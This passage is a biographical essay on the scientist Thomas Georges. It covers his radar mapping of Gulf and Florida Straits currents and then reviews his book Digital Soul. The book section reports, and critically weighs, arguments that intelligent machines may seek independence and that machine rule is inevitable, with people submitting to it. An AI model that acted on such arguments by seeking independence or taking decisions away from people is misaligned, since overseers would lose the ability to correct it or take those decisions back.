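His best-known ocean results came from a pair of Navy radars in Texas and Virginia. The radars were used mainly for drug surveillance and tracked more than 60,000 flights a year, according to *Cold War to Counter Drug* in Microwave Journal. In the 1996 *Nature* paper *Large-scale mapping of ocean surface currents with dual over-the-horizon radars*, Georges, Harlan and Lematta used both at once to map currents in the Florida Straits. The Straits lie roughly east of the Texas radar and south of the Virginia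 one, so the beams crossed at a wide angle and the team could measure both the speed and direction of the currents.

Earlier studies of currents had used one radar. NOAA (1996) announced that the mapped water was 900 miles from the radars and that the test had used only 2 per cent of their potential coverage. Georges said that "we know practically nothing" about ocean currents and how they change, and suggested that idle radars around the world could map them. His claim about how little was known was exaggerated for the Florida Current, which oceanographers knew well enough to check the radar against, but fairer for the Caribbean.

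The most direct check of the radar measurements came from the research vessel *Gyre*. On 14 June 1995, the Texas radar mapped the current along its beam over 230,000 square kilometres. Meanwhile, the *Gyre* twice crossed the Loop Current, the main flow through the eastern Gulf, and measured the water's speed with sound. *Comparison of over-the-horizon radar surface-current measurements in the Gulf of Mexico* (Harlan, Georges and Biggs, 1998) reports a root-mean-square difference of 27 centimetres a second between the ship and radar measurements.

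Harlan, Georges and Biggs attributed the mismatch between the radar and ship measurements to leftover ionospheric shifts and to the different ways the two instruments sampled the sea. The ship's shallowest reading centred on a depth of 10 metres, while the radar measured the surface and averaged it over about 15 kilometres. An error of 27 centimetres a second is tolerable in a current of 1 metre a second or more, but it would hide many weaker currents. The figure is a best case because it excludes radar data below a quality threshold.

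In *A test of ocean surface-current mapping with over-the-horizon radar*, Georges, Harlan and colleagues (1998) mapped currents with the Virginia radar alone. They observed 210,000 square kilometres for two days, including the Florida Straits and parts of the Gulf up to 1,500 kilometres away. Georges applied the land-echo correction he had doubted in 1986. The map had a resolution of 10 to 15 kilometres and agreed with the known currents. Satellite measurements of sea-surface height supported one detail, a southwestward flow of more than 1 metre a second where the Loop Current meets an eddy called the Tortugas Gyre. The team concluded that consistent maps might require repeated observations over several days.

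In a shorter test over a larger area, Harlan and Georges (1996) used the Texas radar to map 1.2 million square kilometres of the Gulf and the Caribbean in five hours. In *Bathymetric effects on the Caribbean western boundary current*, they reported eddies and forks in the current that nobody had seen before and attributed them to the shape of the sea floor. These details are interesting because they are new, but that also makes them hard to check, particularly after only five hours of averaging.

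A hurricane leaves little time for averaging but produces a strong signal. Harlan and Georges (1997), in *Observations of Hurricane Hortense with two over-the-horizon radars*, mapped wind direction and currents around the storm on 12 September 1996. The currents lagged the wind by about three hours and were strongest to the right of the storm's track. In the storm's wake, the water turned in the slow circles that the Earth's rotation produces. Oceanographers expect this pattern from a northern-hemisphere hurricane, which is some evidence that the radars were measuring the sea correctly.

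Georges came closest to regular monitoring in 1997. *Observations of the Florida Current with two over-the-horizon radars* (Georges, Harlan and colleagues, 1998) presents ten maps made between March and August of that year. They show the current meandering as eddies moved east through the Straits, and satellite data showed the eddies developing upstream in the Gulf. In 1984, he and Jones had simulated measuring the same current with underwater sound. Ten maps in about six months are enough to show that the current meanders, but far too few for search parties or forecasters to use.

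### Why coastal radars took over

The Air Force shut down the eastern radars in October 1997. Air Combat Command, which was in charge of them, cites high operating costs and outdated technology in its fact sheet *Over the Horizon Backscatter Radar*. Georges had argued that collecting ocean data would add little extra cost, but that no longer held, since anyone who wanted the data would have had to pay for the whole system. By 1999, restarting the radars would have taken at least two years. The government sold the transmitter site in Maine at auction in 2012, and the operations centres became office space.

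The Navy's radars kept running, but scientists had limited time on them. By the time of *A near-real-time, high-resolution, ocean-surface-current mapping system* (2001), Harlan, Georges and colleagues could map currents almost as the data arrived. In the Yucatan Channel, where water enters the Gulf from the south, they found strong southward flow on the eastern side about half the time. Drifting buoys supported this finding, and the radar currents correlated with satellite estimates at 0.78. The team proposed building radars just for the ocean, with smaller and cheaper antennas. Two of them could cover the whole Gulf and the hurricane approaches to the East Coast.

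Coastal radar became the routine tool in the United States instead. It also uses Bragg scatter, but its signal follows the curved surface of the salty, conducting sea for up to about 200 kilometres without reaching the ionosphere. The American version came from Georges's own laboratory, where Barrick and Evans reported on an early system in *Implementation of Coastal Current-Mapping HF Radar System* (1976). According to Harlan, Terrill and colleagues (2010), in *The Integrated Ocean Observing System High-Frequency Radar Network*, no existing radar company wanted to sell it, so a small group left NOAA in the early 1980s and started their own company.

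The military radars' advantage came largely from the size of their antennas. At a wavelength of 20 metres, a beam one degree wide requires an antenna more than a kilometre long, and the Air Force's receiving antennas were up to 1.5 kilometres long. Most American coastal radars instead compare the signals in a few small antenna elements to work out where each echo came from, which doesn't require a narrow beam. Universities could buy and run such radars themselves, without asking the military for time.

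By 2010 the national network had more than 100 radars from 30 institutions and produced maps every hour. Harlan was working on it at NOAA by then. The Coast Guard had added data from the Mid-Atlantic coast to its search-planning software in May 2009, and in one example the data cut the search area by two-thirds after 96 hours. Responders also used coastal radar to follow oil from the *Cosco Busan* in San Francisco Bay in 2007 and from the Deepwater Horizon in 2010.

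This choice limited the area covered, because the coastal network can't map the middle of the Gulf or the Caribbean. Satellites fill part of the gap. According to the National Academies' *Active Earth Remote Sensing for Ocean Applications*, the United States launched its first oceanographic satellite, Seasat-A, in 1978. The growth of satellite measurement probably weakened the case for reviving the big radars.

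In 2026 NOAA still publishes coastal radar data through a national server, often within three hours. Over-the-horizon radar has also become a military priority again. Canada has formally agreed to acquire Australian technology, and Aviation Week's *Canada Formalizes Purchase Of Australian Over-The-Horizon Radar* describes the deal as Australia's largest defence export. Arthur (2026), in *Canada to plug surveillance gaps with Aussie over-the-horizon radar*, values it at about US$1.75 billion.

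Trevithick (2026) reports in *Alaska's HAARP Site Now Being Used To Test New Air Force Over-The-Horizon* that the US Air Force is testing new equipment in Alaska with HAARP, a transmitter built to study the ionosphere by heating it with radio waves. In one test, receivers at Cold Bay detected aircraft beyond the horizon over the Gulf of Alaska and the Bering Sea, according to *Military test used HAARP and Cold Bay receivers to detect aircraft* (Alaska News, 2026). Researchers still study what the newest over-the-horizon radars could measure at sea, but surveillance takes priority, as it did when Georges and Harlan borrowed radar time from the Navy.

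## How did he come to write about intelligent machines, and what did he say?

### A writer before he retired

Before *Digital Soul*, Georges wrote a book on business and technical writing. It was published by 1984, when he was computing the paths of sound waves at NOAA. His biography in the Florida Straits paper doesn't give the book's title, so we can't tell what he advised, but the paper is unusually easy to follow for its kind. Jones and colleagues titled its first two sections "The Problem" and "A Solution" and its last "The Next Step". They explained a "hop", their unit for counting a sound ray's returns to a given depth, by comparing it to the bounce of a ball. They also told readers where to draw a line across a graph to find the sequence of pulses at any distance. Georges was one of three authors, and the only one whose biography lists a book about writing.

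The publisher calls him an "award-winning science writer" in its description of *Digital Soul* but does not name the award, so the phrase is weaker evidence than the earlier book.

Georges left government research in 2000, and Westview Press published *Digital Soul* in hardcover on 18 March 2003. Three years is a reasonable time to write a book of this length, so he probably wrote most of it after he retired, though he may have begun earlier.

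Neither his publisher nor his reviewers explain why a radar scientist took up artificial intelligence. The closest thing to an explanation is on his guest page at Coast to Coast AM, which says the book is for "ordinary people who are curious enough to ask questions" and who want to make informed decisions about how AI develops. His personal reasons for writing it may have been different. He went on the programme to talk about the same decisions. The page also lists an episode about Lemuria, a mythical lost continent, so he was not addressing specialists.

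### From chess to consciousness

Georges opens the book by saying that "just about everyone has an opinion" on the prospects for artificial intelligence and artificial life. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, the first half covers machine intelligence, then consciousness, emotions, neurosis and moral awareness. The second half covers the social consequences, including whether machines will take over the world. Many of the illustrations come from *Star Trek* and other science fiction.

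Max Hocutt, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Alabama, summarised Georges's case for machine intelligence in a hostile 2003 review for *Metapsychology*. By his account, Georges argued that machines are already "smarter than we are" because some play chess better than world champions and others diagnose illness better than doctors. Hocutt thought this contradicted Georges's claim that it is meaningless to talk about intelligence and compare IQs.

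The contradiction is smaller than Hocutt makes it sound. Someone can deny that a single scale of intelligence exists and still say that a machine beats people at chess. But then "smarter than we are" can only mean "better than we are at a number of particular things", and no number of such skills shows that a machine has a mind. Georges needed a further argument to conclude from a machine's skills that it thinks and feels.

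For this half of the book, he drew on several well-known writers who disagree with one another. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed in 1950 that people should judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human in written conversation. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple parts, none of which can think on its own. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, traced the sense of self to a system's ability to represent itself. These three views support the idea that machines can think. Roger Penrose, the fourth main source that Publishers Weekly lists for this half, disagreed. He argued that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules can prove, so human thought must be more than computation.

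They disagree about whether a thing that does everything a mind does must be a mind. If consciousness depends only on how the parts of a brain affect one another, a machine whose parts interact in the same way should be conscious too. If it depends on what the parts are made of, or on a physical process that a computer can't imitate, a machine could behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Talking to the machine can't settle the matter, because it could say it was in pain without feeling any.

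Clay Evans reports in his newspaper review, *Some soup for the 'Digital Soul'*, that Georges expected people to build machines that closely replicate human consciousness "in the relatively near future" and that outperform the human brain in certain respects. The second prediction has come true many times. People still dispute whether any machine is conscious, for much the same reason as in 2003.

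### Freedom, blame and the off switch

Georges listed the consequences as questions in his preface, and Evans quotes several of them. Georges asked how people would react to learning that "the club of sentient beings is not as exclusive as they thought," and what would happen to belief in God and to "our notions of freedom and dignity." He also asked what rights and responsibilities machines have if they can be conscious, and whether a person who disconnected one could be guilty of murder.

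Evans and Hocutt both name the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, who published *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* in 1971, as an influence on Georges. Skinner held that people's behaviour comes from their genes and surroundings, and that crediting or blaming an inner self gets in the way of designing better surroundings. Georges wrote in a similar spirit about "inflated concepts of freedom and human dignity", and he questioned common ideas of personal responsibility, crime and punishment.

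This is why a book about computers is also so much about people. If a human being is a kind of machine, then other kinds of machine could in principle think and feel, and human choices have causes, just as a computer's outputs do. Hocutt reports Georges's argument that intelligent machines might come to want independence, as people do, but that both would remain under the control of their internal structure and their environment.

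Many philosophers would accept his premise but reject his conclusion. On their view, a person is responsible for an act if it came from his own reasons and he could have responded to better ones, even if those reasons had causes. A man who plans a theft differs from one who takes a coat by mistake, even if physics governs them both. Georges's doubts about punishment depend on the stronger claim that responsibility requires a choice with no prior cause. Without that claim, he could still argue that prisons work badly, but he would need evidence about prisons.

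The question about murder also depends on whether a conscious machine can be restarted with its memory intact. If it can, switching it off is closer to giving a patient an anaesthetic than to killing one. Wiping its memory would be much more like killing. People have never needed a law for that distinction, because nobody can restart a dead person, so existing ideas about murder would not simply carry over.

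Georges opposed blind belief and quoted the biologist Richard Dawkins, who objects to religion because it teaches people to be content without understanding the world. Evans expected Georges's answer to the question about God to alienate traditional believers. According to Evans, Georges also disagreed with scientists who claim that research should have no limits and that the uses of a discovery are no concern of the person who made it.

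### A science of values

Georges wanted people to think through the consequences before they built intelligent machines, and he hoped for a partnership between people and machines, which Evans calls "a kind of human-machine symbiosis". According to Hocutt, Georges wanted engineers to study "behavioral engineering", the deliberate shaping of conduct that Skinner had portrayed in his novel *Walden Two*, along with a new "science of values". This science would work out terms on which people and intelligent machines could live together. With enough data and the right goals, machines might help to end war, hunger, overpopulation and bad government. In the distant future, an improved human species might even merge with them.

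In a science of values, researchers could measure what people care about and forecast how a policy will affect it. Suppose a machine has the task of reducing hunger while protecting forests. It can estimate how much food a cleared valley would produce and how many species would disappear, perhaps far better than a government department could. But it also needs to know how many species a given amount of food is worth, and no forecast contains that number. Surveys could show what people would accept, but a farmer and a botanist would answer differently, so somebody has to decide whose answers count and by what procedure.

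This is an old difficulty for anyone who hopes to get moral conclusions from science, and it matters more when a machine will act on them. The project still has some value, because many disagreements about values are partly disagreements about facts, and better facts would shrink them. Hocutt's complaint was mostly about who would be in charge. He had some sympathy for the approach, judging by the subtitle of his book *Grounded Ethics: The Empirical Bases of Normative Judgments*.

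### Rule by engineers?

Hocutt read *Digital Soul* as a plea for rule by machines and the engineers who tend them. According to Hocutt, Georges thought that machine rule was inevitable and resistance futile, that people should adapt to it even if they had to submit their wills to the machines, and that society would need "authoritarian control" instead of unlimited democracy. In Evans's much milder reading, Georges was "just arguing" that people should consider the many possible results of building truly intelligent machines before they build them.

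Hocutt's review is hard to use as evidence because it is nearly all sarcastic paraphrase. He quotes only three short phrases, none of them about authority or democracy. "Master of the Universe", the job he says Georges reserves for the computer engineer, is Hocutt's own joke. He presents no separate argument against the book and relies on his summary to make it look absurd.

Evans liked the book but noticed some of the same things as the hostile reviewer: the attack on inflated ideas of freedom, the debt to Skinner, and the hope of a partnership with machines. Evans also remarked that Georges was no libertarian. The ideas that both reviewers noticed are very likely in the book, since the two held opposite opinions of it.

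It is harder to tell how far Georges went from there. He wrote for ordinary people so that they could make informed decisions about AI, which he would have had little reason to do if he wanted engineers to govern. The publisher also presents the book as a challenge to "all of us" to think about what kind of world we want, "before it's too late", which makes little sense if the outcome is fixed. This is only moderate evidence, because publishers would rather present a book as a warning than as a surrender. His criticism of irresponsible scientists fits either reading. It could mean that scientists should accept limits set by the public, or that they should decide what is good for the public.

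Most plausibly, Georges thought intelligent machines were coming whatever anyone did, but that people could still choose the terms. That would explain both the inevitability in Hocutt's account and the caution in Evans's. Hocutt still has a good objection, though he never quite states it. If the terms include handing decisions to machines because they make better ones, people may lose the ability to take those decisions back, however cautious they were at the start.

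Much also depends on which decisions people hand over to machines. A passenger still chooses where a self-driving car goes, but a machine that governed a society would also choose the society's goals. The publisher's description does not make this distinction. It mentions the fear of machines taking over the world alongside the machines that already control "critical aspects of our lives".

### Did he know enough to write it?

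Georges had no record of research in AI. His Coast to Coast AM page lists the fields he worked in for the government, and AI is not among them. Evans credits him with a "solid grasp" of artificial intelligence but does not explain the basis for that judgment.

The Texas A&M library catalogue records six pages of references in "Digital Soul". According to Publishers Weekly, Georges relied most in the first half on popular accounts by people who had worked on computing or the mind, or had at least argued about them at length. In the second half he relied on several magazine articles and on popular books by Richard Dawkins and the astronomer Carl Sagan, neither of whom was an AI researcher. The chapters on whether machines would take over, the most disputed subject in the book, therefore had the weakest support.

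Georges's position as an outsider to AI matters more for some claims than for others. To predict that conscious machines will arrive relatively soon, a writer needs to know how fast the field is moving and what is holding it up, and Georges had to rely on others for that. A writer who relies on popular accounts also tends to repeat their mistakes, because he can't check them against his own experience. Being an outsider matters less when the question is whether a feeling machine should have rights. An AI researcher can explain how the machine works but has no special authority on what people would owe it, so an intelligent outsider may answer as well as anyone.

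Publishers Weekly said that Georges treated his questions "thoroughly, if derivatively", and saw the book's strength in its wide coverage and straightforward prose. Evans also found the ideas mostly unoriginal, but entertainingly put together and easy to follow. Of the reviewers, only Hocutt disliked the writing, which he called "charmless". The lack of original ideas was not much of a failing in a book for people with little or no technical background. Giving those readers a one-sided picture would have been worse, and Georges deserves credit for using Penrose, who at least gave them a serious opponent of the idea that machines can think.
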